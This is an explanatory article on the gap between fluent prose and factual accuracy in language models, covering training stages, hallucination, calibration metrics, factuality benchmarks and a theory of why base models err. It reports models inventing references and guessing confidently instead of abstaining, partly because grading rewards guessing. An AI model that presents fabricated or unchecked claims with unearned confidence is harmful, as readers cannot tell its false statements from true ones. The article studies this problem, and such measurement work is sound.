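# The gap between fluency and factual reliability in language models

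## What fluency and factual reliability mean, and how they can come apart

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their text is nearly always fluent, meaning grammatical, coherent and in a suitable style, but it can still be false. Factual reliability means how often a model's statements are true and how well the model flags or withholds statements that may be false.

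Reference lists show the difference between fluency and factual reliability well, because anyone can look up whether a paper exists. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, in APA format and without commentary. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, returned 215 references, of which an automated checker could verify 22. Eight of its nine entries on political science were the same real book, Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), listed under different years. Another small model, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic. A single invented entry looks much like a real one, so a reader has to search a catalogue or notice repetition across the list to detect it.

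### How developers train a model

Models work with tokens, which *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes as chunks that may be words, parts of words or single characters. A model's vocabulary typically holds between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns each of these a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token throughout a collection of trillions of tokens, mostly web pages with some code, books and papers. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model.

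That procedure doesn't check whether statements are true. It makes a true statement more probable only to the extent that the training text supports it. Citation formats appear very often in that text, but a particular author and obscure title may appear together only once or never. Barolo connects fabricated references with models' tendency to produce frequent tokens more readily than rare ones, which is consistent with the Smiths.

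A base model is awkward to use because it continues the user's text instead of replying to it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with George W. Bush, then runs on into scraps of news, an internet gambling law and a remark about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two tidy sentences and gives the dates of Bush's two terms. Both outputs name the right president, but the second is much better presented.

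Post-training is the name for everything that happens after the base model, and in Lambert's account it has three main parts.

Instruction tuning comes first. Developers train the model to predict good responses to example requests, token by token, as in pretraining. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score, higher for answers that people would probably prefer. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from changing too much. A simpler method, direct preference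 optimisation, trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer, and preference is relative. Lambert points out that the model can learn from a comparison even when every answer in it is incorrect. If a person compares two wrong answers and picks the one that reads better, that choice rewards the writing.

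The most recent addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A program checks the model's output, for instance by comparing its final answer to a math problem with the known answer or by running tests on its code. This rewards correctness directly, but only on tasks that a program can check. There is no ready-made checker for a biography or an account of a legal dispute.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and preference tuning gives it taste. It adds that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. If that is right, this kind of training will not add a missing paper to a model's memory, but it may change whether the model invents a title or gives no title when the paper is missing.

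The division is a little too neat. Lambert agrees that preference training is largely about style, but he rejects the idea that post-training as a whole is superficial, citing base models that start to write out long chains of reasoning after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Post-training recipes also differ. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two open pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which both use instruction tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then RLVR. According to *What Broke & Why*, work on verifiable rewards often leaves out preference tuning. Some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one. The companies with the leading models do not publish their full recipes. A finding about "post-training" may therefore concern only one of these steps.

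### Errors, silence and confidence

Factual accuracy is the share of a model's statements, or of its answers to a set of questions, that are true. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word only for plausible falsehoods, so a spelling mistake does not count. They also mention another common definition, under which a hallucination is any output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. If a model makes up a birthday that happens to be correct, its answer is a hallucination under this second definition but not under theirs.

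Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. A model that returns two references when asked for ten is partly abstaining. The request in the opening example made this difficult because it required ten distinct entries with no comments on them. Abstaining scores no points on a test that counts only right answers, but it avoids giving the reader a false answer.

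Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) strictly distinguish calibration from accuracy and compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. One model is less confident in the answers it gets wrong, so its user knows which ones to check. The other model's mistakes look exactly like its correct answers. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without helping its user tell which answers to doubt, for example if it gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time.

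Confidence can mean the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, a statement such as "I am 80% sure" (known as verbalised confidence), or behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can conflict within a single model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that users see only the generated text, so they may miss a useful warning in the token probabilities.

### Translation and summarisation had the problem first

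Evaluators were separating good prose from correct content long before chatbots. ALPAC, a United States advisory committee on automatic language processing, wanted a standard way to grade translations by people and machines. Its *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) describes the procedure that John B. Carroll devised, using a Russian book on machines and thought. Raters scored each English sentence for intelligibility without looking at the original. To score fidelity, they read the translation first, then the original or a careful English version of it, and marked how much the second reading added to what they had understood from the first. A higher score meant a less faithful translation.

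Carroll considered the two qualities conceptually independent, since a sentence could be perfectly clear and still wrong. But in the translations he studied, the average scores for the two were almost perfectly correlated. Machine output that had lost the meaning was usually also hard to read, so clumsy English was a fairly reliable sign of inaccurate content.

Later evaluators judged the two separately, calling them fluency and adequacy. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes tests for the US Advanced Research Projects Agency in which readers judged whether each sentence read like good English, without access to a correct translation. In a separate pass, they judged adequacy by looking in the machine translation for the information in each fragment of a professional one. The first WMT campaign, a shared evaluation of translation systems in 2006,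 also relied on ratings of both, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021).

When neural networks replaced the older statistical translation systems, clumsy English became a much less useful warning of a bad translation. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) compared both kinds of system on texts unlike those in their training data. Both lost much of the meaning, but the neural translations were often fluent and inaccurate, which was rare among the statistical ones. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) observes that people who need a translation can judge its fluency immediately, while errors in meaning affect their trust only if they later learn that the translation was wrong. The paper describes misleading translations as rare in the systems it examined, so the concern was mainly that they were hard to catch.

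In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) explain that a reader can judge a translation's fluency from the output alone, but adequacy is a relation between the output and its source. Reading the output more carefully therefore does not help a reader judge adequacy. Their example is the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which does not specify whose proposal it was. A translation that specifies Mohan's proposal may be perfectly fluent, but it adds a fact that the source does not contain.

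Summarisation systems had the same problem around 2020. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) shows several neural systems' summaries of a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith, who had just become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. In one summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" was elected mayor. Another described Sadiq Khan, the likely Labour rival, as a former mayor. In a third, "Zac Goldwin" was trying to become Labour's candidate. All three were fluent and on topic, and they scored well on ROUGE, the usual automatic metric, which counts words shared with a human-written summary.

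Maynez and colleagues separated two kinds of unsupported content. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the document, as with Khan's supposed past as mayor. Extrinsic hallucinations add something the document does not contain, like the name Nigel. The "Goldwin" summary also dated the election to 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Because a detail can be unfaithful to the source and still be true, Maynez and colleagues treat faithfulness and factuality as different properties. A chatbot answering from its parameters usually has no source document, so the reader has to compare the answer with the world, which takes much more work than comparing it with one BBC article.

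### What "the gap" can mean

Writers on this subject use "the gap" to mean at least three things, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

Training can raise the ratings that people, or a reward model standing in for them, give a model's answers while raising the share of correct answers less or not at all. RLHF is the obvious possible cause because it trains on approval. Raters who do not look up references might well prefer ten neatly formatted fake ones to two real ones. Detecting this requires measuring both how people rate the answers and whether the same answers are true.

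A model's confidence can exceed its accuracy. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of a set of answers and 70% of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, however well it writes. Higher accuracy alone does not close this gap, because confidence may rise just as fast.

A model can also answer when it should abstain. This fault overlaps with overconfidence but is distinct from it. A model might accurately label a guess as 30% likely to be right, yet still give it to a reader who copies the answer and leaves out the percentage. How often a model should abstain depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A doubtful reference may be useful to someone looking for leads, but not to a lawyer about to file a brief.

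Calling any of these gaps "widening" requires a baseline, and subtracting accuracy from fluency gives a poor one because fluency is already close to its ceiling. Even the one-billion-parameter model in the opening example could format a citation, so later models have much more room to improve in accuracy than in form. The invented figures below, for 100 answers from an older and a newer model, assume that every correct answer is also well written.

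| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Well-written answers | 80 | 99 |
| Right answers | 50 | 75 |
| Well-written but wrong answers | 30 | 24 |
| Badly written and wrong answers | 20 | 1 |
| Share of wrong answers that are well written | 60% | 96% |

The gap between polish and accuracy shrinks from 30 to 24 with the newer model, and users see fewer well-written falsehoods. But bad writing now exposes only one wrong answer in 25, down from two in five. The newer model is therefore an improvement in the number of false statements, but the remaining ones are harder to catch on average.

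The choice of models to compare matters as much as the choice of row. Testing one model before and after a single training step can show what that step did. A comparison of this year's release with last year's mixes changes in size, data and training method, and sometimes in the test as well. Harder questions lower accuracy but leave the prose just as fluent, so the gap seems to grow even if the model has not changed.

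## How the gap is measured

A grader can mark a short answer, such as a date or a name, right or wrong. A chatbot's biography of a minor politician is harder to mark because it may contain thirty or forty statements, and a single verdict on the whole text would not distinguish one wrong date from a completely invented biography. A model's confidence and its willingness to decline to answer need separate measures. Nearly all of these measures ignore how well the model writes.

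### Long answers, claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that carry one piece of information each, and check every statement against a source that readers would trust. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit: 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. The score for one answer is:

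supported statements ÷ all statements in the answer

A model's FActScore is the average of this figure over the prompts it answers. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the procedure and its assumptions: whether the source supports a statement is beyond dispute, every statement matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself.

Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well. Min and colleagues took 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of the statements in each biography, and a separate group compared each statement with Wikipedia. OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Statements were also less reliable near the end of a biography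 than near the beginning, so a test of short answers may miss some of the errors in long ones.

A FActScore can be lower than the share of statements that are true, because statements that annotators label irrelevant also count against it. PerplexityAI lost more points to irrelevant statements than to unsupported ones, partly because it copied stray material from search results. Without the irrelevant statements, its score would be about 85%.

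An "unsupported" statement is not always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported statements and found that 13 each contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven, including a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, had no backing on the relevant pages. Three were annotators' mistakes.

FActScore's largest omission is coverage. A model can raise its score by making only safe claims or by refusing to write about obscure people, because the average excludes refusals. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the share of prompts answered and the number of statements per answer alongside the score. In their comparison, for example, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 wrote about 61 statements per biography and ChatGPT about 37. If 60% of each model's statements were supported, GPT-4's biography would contain about 14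 more supported statements and 10 more unsupported ones.

LongFact, a later test of long answers, includes coverage in the score. As *HalluLens* (2025) explains, its main figure, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of statements that are supported. Recall is the number of supported statements divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, where K is a judgement about how long and detailed an answer people want. In the results *HalluLens* quotes, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but with K set at 64 it scored 73.5, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0. With K at 178, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 66.4. The choice of K can change which model ranks first.

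### Errors of automatic checkers

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they also built automatic checkers. In the basic version, software finds Wikipedia passages related to a statement, and a language model uses them to label the statement true or false. The table compares scores from several checkers and from human annotators on the same biographies. Inst-LLAMA is a small open model.

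| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Inst-LLAMA with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Inst-LLAMA with passages and a word-probability test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Without passages, ChatGPT accepted 90% of the statements in the biographies it had written and ranked the most reliable system last. Inst-LLAMA with passages estimated PerplexityAI's score almost exactly but overestimated ChatGPT's by 17 points, so it ranked ChatGPT above PerplexityAI. *FActScore* reports an error below 2%, and some checker achieves this for each of the three systems, but it is not the same checker each time. Someone testing a new model would need human labels to know which checker to trust.

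An overall score can also be accurate when many of the individual verdicts behind it are wrong. ChatGPT with passages was the better judge of individual statements, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones, which made its overall scores too high. With the word-probability test, Inst-LLAMA made mistakes in both directions, and they largely cancelled out. Inst-LLAMA with this test is therefore reasonable for scoring InstructGPT or ChatGPT as a whole, but poor for showing a reader which sentences to distrust.

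Later checkers use different models and sources. LongFact's checker, SAFE, originally paired GPT-3.5 with Google searches. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a search of Wikipedia to save money. The two versions' counts correlated at 0.93 for supported statements and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The versions therefore agreed less on errors, the count that matters most for a study of falsehoods. *FactAlign* treats the change of source as minor, and it may be for ranking models.

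Leniency is a particular problem when comparing models over time. If a checker tends to accept plausible falsehoods, a newer model whose mistakes are more plausible will score higher even if it makes just as many. Measuring this bias requires people to judge a new sample of the newer model's answers, and adding more questions will not remove it.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

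Measuring overconfidence requires two numbers for every answer: the model's confidence, and 1 or 0 for whether the answer was right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares them in groups. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, use ten groups of equal width, so that answers with 80% to 90% confidence fall into one group and those with 90% to 100% into the next. For each group they take the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. Then they average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

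ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × (difference between confidence and accuracy)

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average of the squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in five answers, all of which are right, and 50% confident in the other five, two of which are right.

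| Confidence | Answers | Right | Part of ECE | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 |
| All | 10 | 7 | ECE = 0.10 | 1.30 ÷ 10 = 0.13 |

Suppose another model also gets seven of the ten right but gives every answer 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero, because its confidence matches its accuracy. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21, which is worse than 0.13. The Brier score reflects a difference that matters to the user here. Someone using the model with varied confidence can accept five answers and look up the rest, while someone using the other would have to look up all ten.

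Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also warn that ECE depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. If all ten answers of the model with varied confidence go into a single group, its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, and its ECE drops from 0.10 to zero because overconfidence in some answers cancels out underconfidence in others. Small groups can make ECE too high. Five answers with 90% confidence cannot include exactly four and a half correct ones, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error on a test this short. ECE also uses absolute differences, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Evaluators can see which is present by plotting each group's accuracy against its confidence in a reliability diagram, where points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

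The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best (lowest) expected score when its stated confidence equals its chance of being right. Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states confidence p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

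The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. For example, an older model might be right half the time and always state 50% confidence, while a newer one is right 80% of the time and always states 100%. The Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.20, while ECE worsens from zero to 0.20. Anyone who looked only at the Brier score would miss that the newer model is overconfident.

To test directly whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, evaluators use AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model with uniform 70% confidence scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the model with 90% and 50% confidence scores 0.86. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the second model had stated 99% and 89% instead, its AUROC would still be 0.86, but its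 ECE would be 0.25.

These measurements depend on how the evaluator obtains the model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can read off the probability that the model assigns to each option. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tried three methods that question the model about a given answer. In the first, they asked whether the answer was correct and measured the probability of the word "true". In the second, they asked for the model's confidence as a percentage, and in the third, they had it choose from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, prompted in its normal chat format, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11 with the probability of "true", 0.41 with percentages and 0.45 with phrases on the same questions.

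Converting phrases into numbers may account for part of the spread. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced the seven phrases evenly, with "very high" equal to 100%, so a model whose "very high" answers are right 95% of the time counts as overconfident. They also asked about all four options for every question, including the three wrong ones, so their figures are not comparable with an ECE computed only on the answers a model chose. A claim that one model is better calibrated than another means little unless both were measured the same way.

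Few developers publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They describe this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. They also say that measuring calibration for long answers remains an unsolved problem. An essay with thirty true statements and five false ones has no single outcome to compare with a single confidence score.

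### Scores that count abstentions

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the company's test of short factual questions, to show what counting only the right answers leaves out. The last three rows of the table follow from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |
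| Right minus wrong, in points | −4 | −51 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini scored two percentage points higher on accuracy than the more cautious model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer reverses the order. Even the more cautious model got most of the hard questions it answered wrong.

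Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a larger test around such a penalty for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They instruct each model to answer only if it is confident, and another model then grades the answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The main score, which they called the Omniscience Index and Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, is:

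net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100. Partial answers and abstentions don't change it, so a model can avoid a penalty by giving a vague answer or by not answering.

The size of the penalty determines how confident a model must be before guessing improves its expected score. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, a model with a chance q of being right gains q − k(1 − q) on average by answering. This is positive only if q is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). Accuracy alone sets k at zero, so any guess is worth making. The net score sets k at one, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. For drug doses, an evaluator might prefer k = 9, which raises the threshold to 90%. No single penalty suits both coding and factual questions. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the test, Artificial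 Analysis argued that a failed attempt can still be useful in coding, whereas a model should never make up facts.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that under their formula, a model that refused every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of the 36 came close to refusing every question, but readers still need the accuracy figure to interpret a net score.

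The same test yields a figure called the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. It can distinguish models with the same accuracy. In the first round of testing, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. The rate is different from the share of all answers that are false, though readers often confuse the two. The invented figures below, for 100 questions with no partial answers, show how much they can differ.

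| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong | 30 | 24 |
| Abstained | 30 | 6 |
| Net score | 10 | 46 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 43% | 26% |
| Hallucination rate | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |

The hallucination rate rises from 50% to 80% even though the newer model gives fewer wrong answers, both in total and as a share of the answers given. The rate rises because its denominator is the number of failures, and the newer model has far fewer of them.

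The rise in the rate doesn't even show that the newer model guesses more readily when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose that on the 30 questions the newer model still fails, the older one behaved identically, with 24 wrong answers and six abstentions. The newer model would then have learned the answers to six questions that the older one got wrong and 24 on which it abstained. The rate would have risen by 30 points even though the newer model behaved no differently on the remaining questions. A fair comparison of willingness to guess would use only the questions that both models fail.

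The choice of questions also affects the result. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard, so these rates don't measure how often a model is wrong in everyday use. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* presents the current version of the test, which drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original, and Artificial Analysis attributes the fall to the new questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that the current version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and corrects faulty ones, and warns against comparing scores across versions.

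### Measuring style on its own

Tests of factual reliability usually don't measure fluency. Min and colleagues, for example, explicitly leave fluency and coherence out of FActScore. Other researchers measure style but not factual accuracy.

Artificial Analysis describes AA-PersonalityBench, in its catalogue *AI Model Evaluations*, as a test of how models communicate rather than whether they are correct. Judges rate 30 personality traits, which the company combines into eight indexes. It also measures 21 characteristics of the text. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) introduces an open-source toolkit for similar work. The toolkit was motivated partly by an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that drew criticism for long, emoji-filled answers on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. It measures traits in models and in the preference data that developers train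 them on, which could help trace a stylistic habit to the preferences that reinforced it.

Personality is broader than fluency, since a model may be warm, blunt or talkative without writing better or worse sentences. AA-PersonalityBench is also limited for tracking trends, because Artificial Analysis gives its scores as percentile ranks from 1 to 100, which show only where a model stands among the others. If every developer's next release wrote more polished prose by the same amount, the ranks would not change. Comparing a percentile rank for style with a percentage for accuracy therefore would not show whether the gap between fluency and factual reliability had changed.

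### Style and truth on the same answers

Measuring the gap directly requires scoring each answer for both fluency and accuracy. Separate averages do not show whether the false answers are the well-written ones. If 90 of a model's 100 answers are well written and 70 of the 100 are correct, anywhere from 20 to 30 could be both well written and wrong.

AA-Briefcase, another test from Artificial Analysis, comes close to such a measure. Models work through 91 office tasks based on large collections of files and produce documents such as spreadsheets and memos. AI judges check each submission against a list of pass-or-fail requirements. They also compare pairs of submissions, once for the quality of the analysis and once for professional presentation. The company combines all three results into a single rating like those used for chess players, which doesn't show when a model has made up for failed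 requirements with better presentation.

Its correctness score also depends partly on form. The judges see the submitted work but not the sources it cites, and they are told to assess citations by whether they are present, specific and well formed. A neatly formatted reference to a nonexistent document could therefore pass. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis also runs, handles this better because its judges compare the finished work with the source documents. Work that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination. The number of submissions that lose credit this way would be a useful statistic, since it counts work that looks complete but is materially false.

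A fuller measure could combine existing methods. In the 1960s, Carroll's raters judged the clarity of translations without seeing the originals, and people or models could similarly rate the style of a chatbot's answers without access to sources. They would need a fixed scale or a fixed set of reference answers to make ratings comparable from year to year. Checking the truth of an answer claim by claim would remove most of the style, because the checker would see bare statements instead of a polished paragraph. Abstentions would need their own category. If every model were given the same questions, an evaluator could then count the well-written false answers and see whether readers could have spotted them from the style ratings.

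## What theory says about plausible errors

A model that can't tell a right birthday from a wrong one will sometimes write a wrong one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues developed this idea into a theorem about base models and argued that the usual way of grading later models rewards guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised both arguments for *Nature* and added an experiment.

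### Generating text and judging it

Kalai and colleagues' proof compares generating a text with judging whether a given text is valid. They consider only plausible texts, which they divide into valid texts and errors. They assume that the training data contain no errors, which favours the model because real web pages contain many.

In the judging task, half of the test examples are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can act as the judge because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are E possible errors, it accepts a text as valid when it gives that text a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is:

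error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V ÷ E − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of test examples that the model judges wrongly.
- V is the number of valid texts and E the number of errors. For birthdays V ÷ E is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

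The factor of 2 arises both when the model accepts errors and when it rejects valid texts. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above 1/E, but the error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. The error therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the model instead rejects valid texts that make up 40% of the training distribution, those texts make up 20% of the test. When δ is zero, the model also gives 40% of its own probability to texts it rejects. Each rejected text gets at most 1/E, so the valid ones together get at most V/E, and errors get the rest of the 40%.

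Suppose a model always answers half of a set of birthday questions correctly and, for the other half, gives all 365 dates the same probability. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the model rejects every date for the second half, including the correct ones. It therefore misclassifies half of the valid examples, or a quarter of the test. With δ at zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.25 − 1/364, or 49.7%, and the actual rate is 49.9%.

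Some models make no errors, which the theorem allows because their δ is large. If 5% of the answers in the training data are "I don't know", a model that always gives that answer has a δ of 0.95, and the bound vanishes. A well-trained base model should have a small δ, because training loss falls as the model gives more probability to text that actually occurs. If the accepted texts had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since δ compares totals at a single cut-off, whereas expected calibration error covers the whole range of confidence.

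### Facts that appear once

A birthday is an arbitrary fact that no rule connects with a name, so a model has to have seen it. An old method of Alan Turing's estimates how many such facts the training data lack. If one birthday statement were removed at random, the remaining data would omit that person only if it was the sole mention. The share of statements that are sole mentions therefore estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will concern somebody new. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* calls this chance the missing mass.

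Suppose the share is 20%. About 80% of the source then consists of birthdays that the model could have learned. A calibrated model can't assign much more than 80% of its probability to dates it is confident about. It has to spread the other 20% thinly over dates it can't tell apart, and about 364 in 365 of those are wrong, so it gets about 20% of birthdays wrong. Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model gives that answer only about as often as it appears in the data.

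The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here s is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With s at 20%, E at 364 wrong dates, N at 100 million and δ at zero, the bound comes to 18%. With N at 10,000, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the bound is negative and uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than s. With N at 100 million, it can be kept to 20.1%.

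The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. The model may have learned the birthdays of people mentioned only once. Their number only indicates how many people the data never mention. The rate also applies only if users ask about people in the same proportions as the training data mention them. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors, as Min and colleagues found with ChatGPT's biographies.

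### Why the errors are well written

The bound has little effect on spelling and grammar because they follow patterns that recur throughout the training data. A good model can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", so its misclassification rate for spelling is close to zero, and doubling that rate still gives a bound near zero. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) credits earlier work by Kalai and Vempala with a similar distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model must observe, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. Under the theorem, a base model can write perfect English but must still get birthdays wrong, so it is likely to produce grammatical sentences with false dates.

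The same theorem covers older language models, which did not write as well. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues give such a model the openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The model uses only the last two words, "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability after each opening. If that probability is 70%, the model is wrong 30% of the time for "she" and 70% of the time for "he", an average of 50%. No other probability improves the average. A model that can use the whole opening does not have this limitation.

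Letter counting is a more recent example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one D. A better method can remove this kind of error, but reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never recorded.

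The once-seen argument doesn't account for invented references, the best-known kind of hallucination. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title usually appears on several web pages, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Few titles should therefore appear only once, yet models are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, which is plausible but is a different explanation.

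### Abstention, novelty and memory

The theorem need not apply to a model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, so they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which few people use directly. In a talk about this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

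Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent false statements, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied the older version of the theory, which had no prompts. They showed that if at most one in a thousand of the statements absent from the training data is true, then with a probability of at least 99%, at least 90% of what the model produces beyond that data is false. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

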